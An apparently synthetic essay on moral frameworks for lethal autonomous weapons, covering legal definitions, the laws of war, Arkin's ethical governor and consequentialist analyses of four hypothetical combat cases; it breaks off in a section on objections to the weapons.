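# Moral frameworks for lethal autonomous weapons, religious and philosophical, and what each would require in combat

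## The weapons, the rules of war and four test cases

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Landmines fit that description, and so do the automatic guns that warships have carried for decades to shoot down incoming missiles. Newer designs search wide areas for something to attack, and militaries are building artificial intelligence into more of them. Governments have argued at the United Nations for over a decade about how far to restrict these weapons. This legal argument rests on a moral one about which principles could make it acceptable for a machine to kill in war.

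Several traditions offer an answer, including the laws of war, three schools of Western moral philosophy (consequentialism, Kantian ethics and virtue ethics), and the teachings of Christianity, Judaism, Islam, Hinduism and Buddhism. Each is a moral framework, a set of principles people can use to judge particular acts. The frameworks lead to the same judgment about many acts of war, so comparing them requires cases hard enough to produce different judgments.

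### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Most governments and campaigners use a definition close to the one above. The US Department of Defense's 2023 definition covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, including weapons that an operator supervises and can override. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) takes this definition as the model of the "standard" view.

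In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, explains how an autonomous weapon selects its targets. Its sensors measure things like heat, shape, movement or radio signals, and it strikes whatever fits a generalised "target profile", such as the radar signature of one type of military vehicle. So the person who switched the weapon on does not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where.

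The standard definition doesn't require artificial intelligence, so a landmine qualifies. Lundgren and Wood think this definition is too broad for most purposes because it covers very different machines. But narrower definitions also have problems. The British Ministry of Defence once reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that Britain had no such weapons.

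The word "lethal" is also used loosely. A UN group of governmental experts (GGE) has spent years drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. The GGE's *Rolling text* (2025) includes a weapon in this category even if its users employ it only to destroy objects, and even if a human operator has set the parameters of its targets.

The Harpy, a flying munition from the Israeli company IAI, is an existing example. The lawyer Aurel Sari describes how it works in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). Its operators can launch it into a chosen area without knowing where any target is. It circles, searches for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on a match. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy breaks off the attack. People do part of the selecting in advance by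 judging that active enemy radars are lawful targets, assembling the library and deciding how confident a match must be. The Harpy does the rest when it finds a signal, tests it and selects the particular radar to destroy.

With a remotely piloted armed drone, a person looks at the target, chooses it and fires, even if the drone flies much of its route by itself. In its review of US policy, Human Rights Watch (2023) classes remotely operated armed drones as semi-autonomous weapons. Under the ICRC's definition, a weapon is not autonomous just because it can navigate by itself or lock on to a target that someone has already picked.

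Writers on the subject often describe the same difference by the operator's place in a "loop", a term Leveringhaus (2022) explains in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*. An operator in the loop decides on each use of force as it happens, as the drone pilot does. An operator on the loop stands by and can override the weapon, and a weapon out of the loop has no operator once deployed. The last two can be hard to distinguish. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of a sentry gun, which a commander can turn off, although no human can watch and react at anything like its speed.

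The definition of an autonomous weapon may still change. The ICRC excludes software that only advises human decision-makers, whereas *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as part of the weapon. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the US directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days.

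So far, militaries have mostly used autonomous weapons against objects rather than people. According to the ICRC, the usual targets are missiles, radars and warships, generally in places without civilians, and a human supervisor can nearly always intervene. Mines are the main exception. Activists say drones that can strike on their own have already been used in a few conflict zones, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

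### Three things "governed" can mean

Someone who wants a moral framework to govern these weapons might want any of three things, and getting one does not guarantee the others.

The most literal way to apply a moral framework is for engineers to write its principles into the weapon's software, so that the weapon would hold its fire whenever a principle ruled out the shot. Sari's Lieber Institute analysis includes a crude version, in which the weapon disengages whenever a strike would require a legal judgement it cannot make. A weapon that cannot weigh civilian harm would therefore break off whenever civilians or their property were at risk. Coding anything subtler is a separate technical problem.

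A framework can instead set standards for the people who design, buy, deploy and command the weapon, as the law already does. Under the GGE on LAWS draft, legal obligations fall on states, on the parties to a conflict and on individuals, "not on machines". The draft would have states limit where and for how long a weapon operates and how many attacks it can make by itself, keep it under a responsible chain of command, and ensure that it can shut down in time. A weapon with no moral rules in its software might meet such standards if its users confined it to attacking enemy warships on an otherwise empty stretch of sea.

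A framework can also be used to judge whether a weapon may exist at all. States have made such judgments before. They banned blinding lasers in 1995, before anyone had fielded them, and most states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, after long experience of their effects. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) called for a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly, but that November states agreed only to keep talking until 2028. Better engineering resolves some objections to a weapon's existence, such as its unpredictability. The objection that no machine should ever kill a human being would still apply to a machine that made no mistakes.

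### The rules that the frameworks share or dispute

Just war theory, the tradition of thinking about when and how people may fight, has two parts. Just cause (in Latin, *jus ad bellum*) concerns whether a state may go to war, and just conduct (*jus in bello*) concerns how its forces may fight. A state that invades its neighbour for land lacks just cause even if its soldiers aim carefully, and a country defending itself violates just conduct if it shells a hospital with patients inside. Leveringhaus takes this division from Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He also adopts Walzer's view that soldiers may intentionally kill combatants but not non-combatants, a view that some later theorists reject. Leveringhaus observes that the debate about autonomous weapons has mostly been about conduct.

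The laws of war, formally called international humanitarian law, also govern conduct. The main rules on attacks appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and the ICRC identifies matching rules in customary law.

Distinction is the rule that forces may attack only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and destroying, capturing or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank meets this test by its nature, while a civilian lorry meets it only while it carries troops to the front. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and their motive can determine whether they are doing so. In the ICRC's example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal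 gain keeps his protection, but one who steals them to help the other side loses it until he stops. Under the Protocol, forces must presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt.

Combatants can gain protection, too. A fighter is *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight", if he is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because of wounds or sickness. The ICRC's online casebook adds that he must commit no hostile act and must not try to escape. He can surrender by raising his hands, throwing away his weapon, showing a white flag or acting in "any other suitable fashion", according to the casebook's entry on surrender. Pretending to surrender is perfidy, a kind of treachery that the law forbids.

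Buchan's *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* (2018) surveys state practice and derives three questions for deciding whether a surrender is valid. Has the person done something that clearly shows he no longer means to fight? Could the other side reasonably be expected to notice the offer, given the conditions? Has he submitted unconditionally to his captor's authority?

When an attack on a lawful target will also harm civilians, proportionality forbids it if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. A speculative or distant advantage does not count. The judgment depends on what the attacker could reasonably foresee at the time, not on the actual outcome. The treaty gives no formula for weighing civilian lives against military gains.

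Attackers must also take precautions, and an attack that passes the proportionality test can still breach this duty. According to the ICRC, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. They must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and warn civilians unless circumstances prevent it. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible at the time, given both military and humanitarian considerations.

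Double effect, a moral doctrine rather than a legal rule, holds that causing a harm one foresees but does not intend may be permissible even when causing an equal harm intentionally would not be. Leveringhaus illustrates it with two bombers. Tim bombs civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender. Tom bombs a munitions factory, knowing that civilians nearby will die. Even if both kill the same number of people, Tim's plan depends on the deaths, while Tom's would work just as well if the neighbourhood were empty.

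In Leveringhaus's summary, Walzer's version of the doctrine sets five conditions for harming non-combatants. The attacker must not intend the harm, must merely foresee it, and must not use it as a means to the good result. The harm must not be excessive in relation to the good achieved, and the attacker must have taken "due care", which for Walzer includes accepting some risk to his own side to spare civilians. Much of this resembles the legal rules on proportionality and precautions. The conditions about intention go further, and it is unclear whose intention they concern when a machine selects the target and the time of attack.

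### The four test cases

The cases that follow are hypothetical and assume that the machine has the facts as described. Leveringhaus similarly holds that, to judge whether programming a machine to kill people is wrong in itself, we have to assume it can tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Real sensors may fall well short of that. The ICRC warns that a soldier laying down his weapon to surrender and one preparing to shoulder it could look much the same to an autonomous weapon.

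Case A concerns surrender. The machine is about to fire on an enemy fighter when he drops his rifle and raises his hands. His unit faked a surrender last week, and there is no evidence of whether he took part or whether he is sincere now. If he is faking, holding fire exposes the machine and any nearby soldiers to attack.

In Case B, civilians are near a target. A four-man mortar crew is shelling a town and will kill ten civilians over the next hour, one every six minutes. The machine can strike the crew now with a 90% chance of stopping the shelling, but the strike will probably kill three civilians next door. After twenty minutes those three will have left, and a strike would have the same chance of success without endangering bystanders. In the meantime, the crew would kill three or four people in the town.

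Case C is a lawful but needless killing. An enemy soldier is bathing, unarmed, far from the fighting and with no civilians nearby. He has not surrendered or been captured, and he is not wounded or sick, so on the usual reading he is not hors de combat. Killing him would gain the machine's side very little. Some lawyers argue that the 1977 Protocol prohibits manifestly unnecessary killing of combatants. Case C uses the more permissive reading, under which the attack is lawful, and leaves open whether it is right.

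In Case D, the unjust war, the machine is ordered to protect an army that has invaded another country without just cause. It would fire only on enemy combatants who attack those troops, and no civilians are in danger. Its fire would still count as an attack, because Article 49 of the Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". The machine would be killing people who are resisting an invasion, and it could do so without breaking any rule of just conduct.

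## The laws of war as the machine's rulebook

Engineers who want to put moral limits into a weapon could start with the rules that already bind soldiers. On this view, a military robot needs the laws of war, the rules of engagement (a military's own orders on when force is allowed, often stricter than the law) and software that enforces both every time, but not a general theory of right and wrong. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009) argue in *Robots in War* for a deliberately modest goal, a robot that breaks the law less often than human soldiers do, even if it isn't truly ethical. They admit that even this may be harder than it sounds.

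### Soldiers' conduct and the case for machines

The best-known defender of this view is Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he doesn't expect any machine to be perfectly ethical in battle, but he is convinced that machines can do better than people. A soldier who can't tell whether a figure in a doorway is armed may shoot first, because waiting could get him killed. A robot has no life to protect, so its commander can have it wait and look again, even if that means losing it. It also feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge.

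Arkin adds that people under stress tend to fit new information to what they already believe. This may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He expects robots to carry sensors better than human eyes and ears and to combine reports from many sources faster than people can. They could also watch the human soldiers beside them and report abuses. His points about fear and anger hold for any software, but his claims about sensors and information were forecasts.

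Much of Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes from a US Army mental-health survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq, conducted between August and October 2006, which included questions about battlefield ethics for the first time (Harben, 2007, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*). About 10% said they had mistreated non-combatants, by damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone when it wasn't necessary. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17% thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported that 44% of Marines and 41% of soldiers would allow torture to save a comrade's life.

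Arkin also reports that 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat people, and those who had lost a member of their team also committed more violations. Both findings fit his view that emotion drives much of the abuse.

The Army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, said that the troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them (Wood, 2007, *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*). That is hard to reconcile with the 10% who admitted mistreating people, though much of what they admitted was damage to property. In the soldiers' answers, 13% reported damaging property needlessly and 6% reported hitting or kicking a non-combatant (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011, *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics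 training during combat deployment*).

None of these figures is a count of unlawful killings, which an armed robot would have to avoid. Arkin cites a 1975 study of Vietnam veterans by Strayer and Ellenhorn. All the men who had been in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat had either seen atrocities or taken part in the murder of non-combatants. These percentages combine witnesses and participants, so they can't show how many men killed unlawfully.

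### How the ethical governor works

Arkin turned his argument into a software design with a three-year, $300,000 grant from the US Army, as the computing magazine Communications of the ACM reported. The design's central part is the ethical governor, named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out, and it lets the robot fire only if the attack passes every check against the coded rules.

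The process can begin only if someone has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and the attack is militarily necessary. The governor first checks whether the robot has identified the target with enough certainty to meet the mission's threshold. If not, the robot can manoeuvre for a better look.

It then checks the prohibitions. Those taken from the laws of war apply to every mission, and changing them requires two-key permission. Others come from the mission's rules of engagement, such as a ban on attacking anything outside a marked zone. Prohibitions can only block an attack, not authorize one. If an attack would violate even one of them, the robot holds its fire, reports and makes a new plan. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, it tells friendly forces to take him prisoner.

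Even if an attack breaks no prohibition, the machine may carry it out only when an active order requires it, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. This is stricter than the law, which lets soldiers attack enemy combatants but never obliges them to.

The last check concerns collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. The software starts with the most effective weapon and tries different release positions to find the one that would destroy the target with the least harm and without breaking a prohibition. It then consults a table that rates the target's military necessity from 1 to 5. Level 1 allows no collateral damage, level 2 allows low damage, levels 3 and 4 allow medium, and level 5 allows high. If the harm is too great, the software tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the robot does not fire.

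Arkin's team made up the values in the table for the demonstration, but the top row is still odd. Under it, this check would never block an attack on a level 5 target, however many civilians the attack was likely to kill, although a separate prohibition might. The legal rule on proportionality has no such exemption for important targets.

Arkin's final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), describes three further components. One builds the constraints into the robot's ordinary behaviour, so that it proposes fewer unlawful attacks. Another, the ethical adaptor, uses a software imitation of guilt to adjust the robot's constraints and settings after it has broken a rule. The third, the responsibility advisor, shows operators what they are taking responsibility for when they send the robot out. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin,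 Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype of this advisor.

The advisor also handles disagreements between the robot and its operators. An operator can always stop an attack. He can also force one that the governor has blocked, but Communications of the ACM reports that two people must then sign off and that the system alerts military lawyers. The prohibitions therefore restrict the robot more than its commanders. Two people willing to break the law could still use the robot to do it, though they would leave a record.

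### What the prototype did

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone. They set the drone's controller to attack every enemy it identified, so that only the governor could prevent an unlawful strike.

In one scenario, the drone found enemy troops at a funeral, in a cemetery inside the zone where it was allowed to attack. The governor blocked the strike because the cemetery was protected as cultural property. That rule protected the graves, not the mourners, and would not have stopped a strike on the same men in an open field. In another scenario, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a position from which the drone could drop a 500-pound bomb without damaging either building, though the blast might kill the people in the taxi.

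In both scenarios the software correctly applied the rules to the facts the simulator gave it, including which people were enemy troops. The tests therefore did not show whether a real drone could determine those facts itself.

In the conclusions of his 2007 technical report, which Schneier reprints in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, Arkin called the work "very preliminary" and listed four "daunting problems". One was turning treaties into a form that a machine can use. He repeated the list in a later article and added a fifth problem, the need for software that is better at telling combatants from non-combatants. He told *Communications of the ACM* that he didn't know whether the Pentagon meant to use his design.

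### Machines as impartial officers of the law

Arkin's argument depends on how badly soldiers behave, so it would weaken if they behaved better. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh starts instead from the purpose of law. In *Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation of the Rule of Law* (2014), he argues that the point of the rule of law is for people to live by principles applied impartially to everyone. In his view, human officials fall short because they are biased, get tired and give in to temptation, but engineers could build machines without these failings. He concludes that anyone who values the rule of law should want machines to administer and enforce as much of it as possible.

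MacIntosh gives the example of a foreign power that wants to arm one side in a civil war but fears its allies would also use the weapons to take revenge on the other side and oppress it because of past religious conflicts. Autonomous weapons programmed by the foreign power might win the war without the reprisals. MacIntosh doesn't think the machines would need to understand all of morality, because the system as a whole has to act morally and each part only has to do its own job. Privates, for example, have fewer responsibilities than corporals, and police officers don't write the laws they enforce.

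But a machine can enforce unfair rules impartially. If a prejudiced commander gave every target in one district the top rating for military necessity, Arkin's governor would apply that rating consistently. MacIntosh accepts part of this point. He says he would withdraw his whole defence of the weapons if he didn't expect them to belong mostly to a system that also settles grievances and uses lethal force only when nothing else will stop an aggressor.

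### Three objections

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist and one of Arkin's main critics, argues in *Killing Made Easy* that the comparison with badly behaved soldiers overlooks an obvious alternative, which is to spend the money on training and monitoring the troops instead. There is some evidence that training works. In the winter of 2007–08, leaders in an infantry brigade in Iraq held sessions of 60 to 90 minutes where they showed their soldiers clips from war films such as *Platoon* and discussed what the characters should have done. Warner and colleagues surveyed the brigade before and after. The share who admitted damaging property needlessly fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%.

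The study had no untrained comparison group, so part of the change may have come from calmer fighting, or soldiers may have been less willing to confess after a lecture on ethics. Arkin could also point out that training leaves gaps. In the 2006 survey, nearly a third of troops said they had faced ethical situations in which they didn't know what to do, despite their ethics training. Still, Warner and colleagues studied real soldiers during a war, while Arkin's robot existed only in a simulator.

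An army could also combine the two approaches by using the governor, an add-on that checks proposed attacks, to check attacks proposed by a person. One aim of Arkin's project was to warn human decision-makers about the ethical consequences of their actions. A drone pilot with such a system would have a second check on each strike, and because he sits far from the battlefield, he doesn't need to shoot first to save himself. Much of the benefit Arkin hopes for therefore doesn't require a weapon that selects its own targets.

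Sharkey also objects that the laws of war can't work as a rulebook without human judgement. A programmer could write "if civilian, do not shoot", but the 1977 Protocol defines a civilian essentially as someone who is not a combatant, which gives a computer nothing to look for. A person can see that a child was forced to carry an empty rifle, or that insurgents are burying their dead. Sharkey doubts that a machine could, because it would have to understand people's intentions. The law also doesn't specify how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify.

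Human commanders have no formula for this either, as Sharkey admits. MacIntosh takes that as a reason for optimism about machines. He says most legal questions have several plausible answers and perhaps no single right one, so a machine could pick one at random and assemble a legal argument for it, and nobody would notice anything wrong. "Good enough is all that law ever is," he writes. That fits poorly with his main argument, because a judge who chose at random between plausible readings would treat identical cases differently, which the rule of law is supposed to prevent. The victims of an air strike also have no chance to appeal, as they might in court.

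The remaining objection is that the law sets a minimum standard, and morality requires more. Sharkey points out that a robot without anger also lacks sympathy. Many people seem to want machines to do more than obey the law. In Arkin's survey for the Army project, 66% of respondents thought robots should meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, although the typical respondent was a well-educated young man who liked technology.

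Arkin's design allows for standards stricter than the laws of war, because commanders can add any prohibition to the rules of engagement. They could, for example, forbid attacks on funerals wherever they take place. The laws of war don't require that rule, so commanders would have to get it from some other moral framework. The people who write the robot's orders therefore need a moral theory, even if the robot doesn't.

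### The four cases

In Case A, the machine must hold its fire. The enemy fighter has dropped his rifle and raised his hands, and he does not lose his protection because others in his unit faked a surrender last week. Arkin's governor would block the shot and call friendly forces to take him prisoner. If the fighter then reached for a weapon, he would become a lawful target again. Arkin's argument for machines is strongest here, since a robot can take a risk that a frightened soldier might not. MacIntosh is less willing to let the robot take that risk. He argues that these machines will be so expensive that losing one could lead to deaths later, so there may be good reason for it to defend itself.

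The law doesn't fully settle Case B. Three civilian deaths would probably not be excessive compared with stopping a mortar crew that is shelling a town, so the machine may strike now. Whether it should wait twenty minutes as a precaution depends on whether waiting is feasible while people in the town are dying.

Arkin's prototype would decide whether to fire based on the commander's rating of the target. With a rating of 1, the governor would block the strike, check again on each cycle and allow it once the three neighbours had left. With a rating of 5, it would let the machine fire at once. The prototype's damage estimate covers only the harm from its own weapon, so the deaths in the town would count only if the commander had allowed for them in the rating. A consequentialist method would instead add up the lives lost either way.

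The framework permits the killing in Case C. On the permissive reading of the law, the bathing soldier is a lawful target, and no civilians are nearby. The prototype's table allows an attack without collateral damage even at the lowest level of necessity, because it weighs the target's importance only against harm to civilians, not against the target's own life. The machine would kill him only if its orders required the attack, as an order to attack all enemy soldiers in the area would.

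The framework does not address Case D. Arkin says he is mostly concerned with how people fight, not with what brought them to war. The invading army would write the rules of engagement, so its orders would oblige the robot to fire, and no rule of just conduct would forbid it. MacIntosh expects such cases to be rare because he thinks only a broadly just society could produce advanced robots. But he lists Russia, China and North Korea as exceptions to the spread of Western values, and all three make advanced weapons. In Arkin's opinion survey, 59% of respondents said an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical, but a robot programmed only with the laws of war would have no grounds to refuse the order in Case D.

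## Consequentialism and the count of lives

Consequentialism offers a way to make the judgments that Arkin's prototype leaves to a commander. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* (2003) describes it as the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. Utilitarianism, the best-known version, judges consequences by the well-being of everyone affected, and an enemy's well-being counts as much as a friend's. In combat, the simplest measure of consequences is the number of people who die.

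Act consequentialism applies this test to each act separately. An act is right if no available alternative has better expected results. A weapon built on this theory would list everything it could do next, estimate the chance of each outcome and choose the option with the best expected total.

Rule consequentialism applies the test to rules. The weapon's designers would work out in advance which rules would do the most good if everyone adopted them, and the weapon would follow those rules without recalculating the consequences each time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* quotes a 1712 version by George Berkeley, who wrote that the good of mankind determines the rule, but "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule".

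### The sum in Case B

An act-consequentialist machine would compare the expected civilian deaths from striking the mortar crew now and from waiting. If it strikes now, it kills the three neighbours, and there is a 10% chance that the crew survives and kills all ten people in the town, which gives 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 4 expected deaths. If it waits twenty minutes, a third of the ten die in the meantime, and there is a 10% chance that the later strike fails and the other two-thirds die, which also gives 10/3 + 0.1 × 20/3 = 4.

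The options tie because waiting saves three neighbours but loses the three people in the town whom a prompt strike would save on average in those twenty minutes (0.9 × 10/3). Any change to the estimates breaks the tie.

| Change to the estimates | Strike now | Wait | Fewer deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 4.0 | Tie |
| Either strike has an 80% chance of success | 5.0 | 4.7 | Wait |
| Each neighbour has a 90% chance of dying, not 100% | 3.7 | 4.0 | Strike now |
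| The neighbours leave after 15 minutes | 4.0 | 3.3 | Wait |
| The crew may move, so a later strike has an 80% chance | 4.0 | 4.7 | Strike now |

Nobody in a battle can reliably tell a 90% chance from an 80% chance. An act consequentialist could point out that random errors in close cases matter little, because both options are about equally good. But if attackers regularly underestimate how many bystanders they will kill, the errors add up over hundreds of strikes, and a fixed rule to wait in close cases might save more lives than a new calculation for each strike.

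The machine also has to compare any other options besides these two. Suppose it could fly in close at once and use a smaller weapon that endangers no neighbours but has only a 70% chance of success. The expected toll would be 0.3 × 10 = 3, lower than for either of the other options. A human crew might refuse such a risky approach, but a commander could send a robot.

So far the sum has left out the four men firing the mortar. Including them adds 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 expected deaths to both options, so it doesn't affect when to strike, but it can affect whether to strike at all. If the crew were going to kill only five people in the town, a strike after twenty minutes would result in an average of two civilian deaths and 3.6 crew deaths, more than the five deaths from doing nothing. A machine that counted all lives equally would let the shelling continue. Most people would reject that result, and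 a consequentialist can avoid it by giving less weight to attackers' lives or by counting the future attacks that the crew's success would encourage.

Favouring one side also changes the answer. If the people in the town are on the machine's side and count double, the weighted death toll is 5 for striking now and 8 for waiting. If the neighbours count double instead, it is 7 for striking now and 4 for waiting. Strict utilitarianism permits neither weighting. The public may be less partial than one would expect. In a survey experiment described in The American Prospect, the prospect of foreign civilian deaths reduced support for using force more than the prospect of American military deaths did, though the sample was not random.

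### When the sum favours breaking the law

In Case A, an act-consequentialist machine might shoot the man with his hands up. Suppose three soldiers are standing nearby and would all die if his surrender were a trick. The expected number of deaths is one if the machine shoots and three times the chance of a trick if it holds fire, so it should shoot if that chance exceeds one in three. If no soldiers are nearby, it should hold fire however likely a trick is, unless losing the machine would lead to more deaths later.

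The same reasoning could lead the weapon to attack civilians. Suppose a war will kill another 1,000 people, and bombing a market would kill 200 but have a 30% chance of making the enemy surrender at once. The bombing would save 300 lives on average and take 200. Generals have long argued that harsh wars are kinder because they are short. The article *The pseudo kindness of wartime lawbreakers* traces this argument through the Lieber Code, the Union army's rules of 1863, which declared that "Sharp wars are brief."

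The 30% estimate is the weak point of the argument, because an attacker can control how much violence he uses but not how the enemy responds. If the true chance is 10%, the bombing would save an expected 100 lives and kill 200. The article finds little historical support for the generals' confidence. In the Franco-Prussian War, harsh Prussian reprisals provoked more resistance, and the shelling of Paris in January 1871 did not bring about its fall.

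Rule consequentialists would forbid both attacks. If machines shot surrendering men whenever the odds looked bad, enemy soldiers would learn that surrender was unsafe and fight on, and more people would die on both sides. An act consequentialist can include this effect in the sum, but the effect of any single shot is too small to measure. A threshold written into software has a much larger effect because every copy of the machine applies it in every battle, so whoever sets it is in practice choosing a rule. Thomas Nagel similarly notes in *War and Massacre* that when people make an exception that seems justified by its results in one conflict, it can set a precedent with disastrous long-term effects.

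Rule consequentialism has a long history in the ethics of war. Richard Brandt defended it in *Utilitarianism and the rules of war* (1972), in an exchange with Nagel. William Shaw argues that utilitarianism is the most plausible moral basis for the existing rules of war. According to *The pseudo kindness of wartime lawbreakers*, Shaw thinks soldiers are much more likely to wrongly attack civilians than to miss a rare chance to save lives by attacking them.

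Some arithmetic supports programming a machine never to attack civilians, with no exception for cases where doing so would save lives. Suppose that such cases make up one situation in 10,000, and that a machine can recognise them with 99% accuracy. In 10,000 situations it would probably find the real one, but it would also raise about 100 false alarms. A machine without the exception in its software would do far better.

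The article objects that Shaw hasn't ruled out rare real cases in which attacking civilians would save more lives. In such a case, more people die if the rule is obeyed, so an act utilitarian has to call obedience wrong. Some writers would therefore allow exceptions. Michael Walzer allows one for a "supreme emergency", when defeat would bring disaster on a whole community. The legal scholar Gabriella Blum has proposed a legal defence for people who break the rules to prevent much greater harm, which in extreme cases could cover killing civilians or prisoners. Stephen Nathanson, who wrote *A rule-utilitarian defense of noncombatant immunity* (2012), warns that Walzer's exception "opens the floodgates". Kantians object instead that the whole method treats people as numbers.

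### The bathing soldier and the unjust war

In Case C, consequentialism is stricter than the law because the bathing soldier's own life counts. Killing him might save the people he would later have killed, but that number is probably small. In a war between two equal armies that each lose a tenth of their soldiers, the average soldier accounts for a tenth of an enemy death. Killing him would take one life to save about a tenth of one. It would make sense only if the machine weighted the lives of its own side's soldiers more than ten times as heavily as those of enemy soldiers, or if his death would noticeably shorten the war.

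The machine may also have gentler options. In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, the philosopher Nathan Wood grants everything that defenders claim about robots' aim, speed and ability to take risks, and concludes that such robots would rarely need to kill. They could shoot to wound, and ask a human operator whenever killing seemed necessary. His argument from necessity assumes that these robots would fight about as well as lethal ones, and he accepts that it would fail if lethal weapons proved more effective. That hardly matters for the bathing soldier, since killing him gains so little. A rule consequentialist could reach the same verdict with a rule against killing soldiers who pose no immediate threat. Following that rule might be too dangerous for human infantry, but a robot can take that risk.

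In Case D, an act-consequentialist machine would have to forecast the whole war, including what happens if the invasion succeeds. It would usually refuse to protect the invaders, because its fire would kill defenders and help an unjust conquest. But a short-sighted count of lives can favour the invader. If the defenders are going to lose anyway, a quick defeat kills fewer people than a long one. The Prussian commander Helmuth von Moltke used this reasoning to blame the French for fighting on in 1870. But John Stuart Mill argued that even hopeless resistance adds to the conqueror's losses, which discourages the next conqueror.

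A rule consequentialist would want machines to refuse to fight for aggressors. Such a rule is hard to apply, because nearly every government says it is defending itself, and an aggressor could remove the rule from the software. Nagel mentions but doesn't pursue the more drastic possibility that a policy of never using military force might do less harm in the long run than deciding case by case. That policy would give a pacifist state little protection if its neighbours kept their armies.

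### The case for the weapons

The most obvious benefit is that sending machines in place of soldiers can save the soldiers' lives. Bradley Strawser, a philosopher who has defended remotely piloted drones, argues that a state fighting a just war must not expose its soldiers to unnecessary lethal risk, so it has a duty to use a drone if the drone can do a pilot's job equally well. This duty applies only to just actions, so it does not support the invaders in Case D.

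Strawser thinks that objections to autonomous weapons outweigh the duty. Erich Riesen disagrees in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the Blog of the APA. He extends Strawser's principle to psychological harm and guilt, which drone pilots suffer even when thousands of miles from the battle. He argues that spreading the blame for a mistaken killing across designers, testers and regulators would do less harm than leaving one young soldier to carry it, just as a hundred people in slight pain are better off than one person in agony. In his view, the machines would only have to obey the laws of war as well as human-operated weapons do.

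Remotely piloted drones already keep the pilot out of danger, so the extra benefit of autonomy on many missions is mainly psychological. Even a few additional civilian deaths could outweigh it.

Riesen's other argument is that autonomous weapons could save enemy lives. Like Arkin, he thinks commanders could demand more caution from a robot than from a soldier. He also thinks they could use non-lethal weapons more often, and he cites a proposal by the engineer John Canning for machines that attack weapons instead of the people holding them. Better aim could save still more lives, though Riesen acknowledges that remotely piloted machines share some of these benefits.

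Ognjen Arandjelović, in *A Case for 'Killer Robots'*, goes further and predicts fewer and less deadly wars. If two powerful states both have robot armies, he argues, a battle between them would achieve little. If only one has them, the weaker state would be "nothing short of insane" to fight. If it surrendered, it might be occupied, but it would have lost the war anyway, and its soldiers would still be alive.

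Both steps are doubtful. After one robot army destroys the other, the losing state still has people who can fight, and the winner still has to make them submit. Weaker states also often resist stronger ones, as France did after its army's defeat in 1870. If they stopped resisting, conquest would become easier, which was Mill's worry.

Deterrence raises a similar problem. Amy Zegart argues in Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* that a state with armed drones can more credibly threaten to keep fighting, because drones make fighting easier to sustain. Such a threat could persuade an aggressor to back down without a battle, but it could equally help an aggressor force a weaker neighbour to give in.

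### The case against them

A weapon can make each war less deadly and still increase the total number of deaths. If it reduced deaths per war by a fifth but made wars a quarter more common, the total would stay the same (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), and any larger increase in wars would raise it. Critics expect autonomous weapons to make wars more common because leaders who don't expect to lose soldiers lose one of their main reasons to avoid war. Riesen replies that the same objection applies to every technology that protects soldiers, and that critics need evidence that autonomous weapons are worse.

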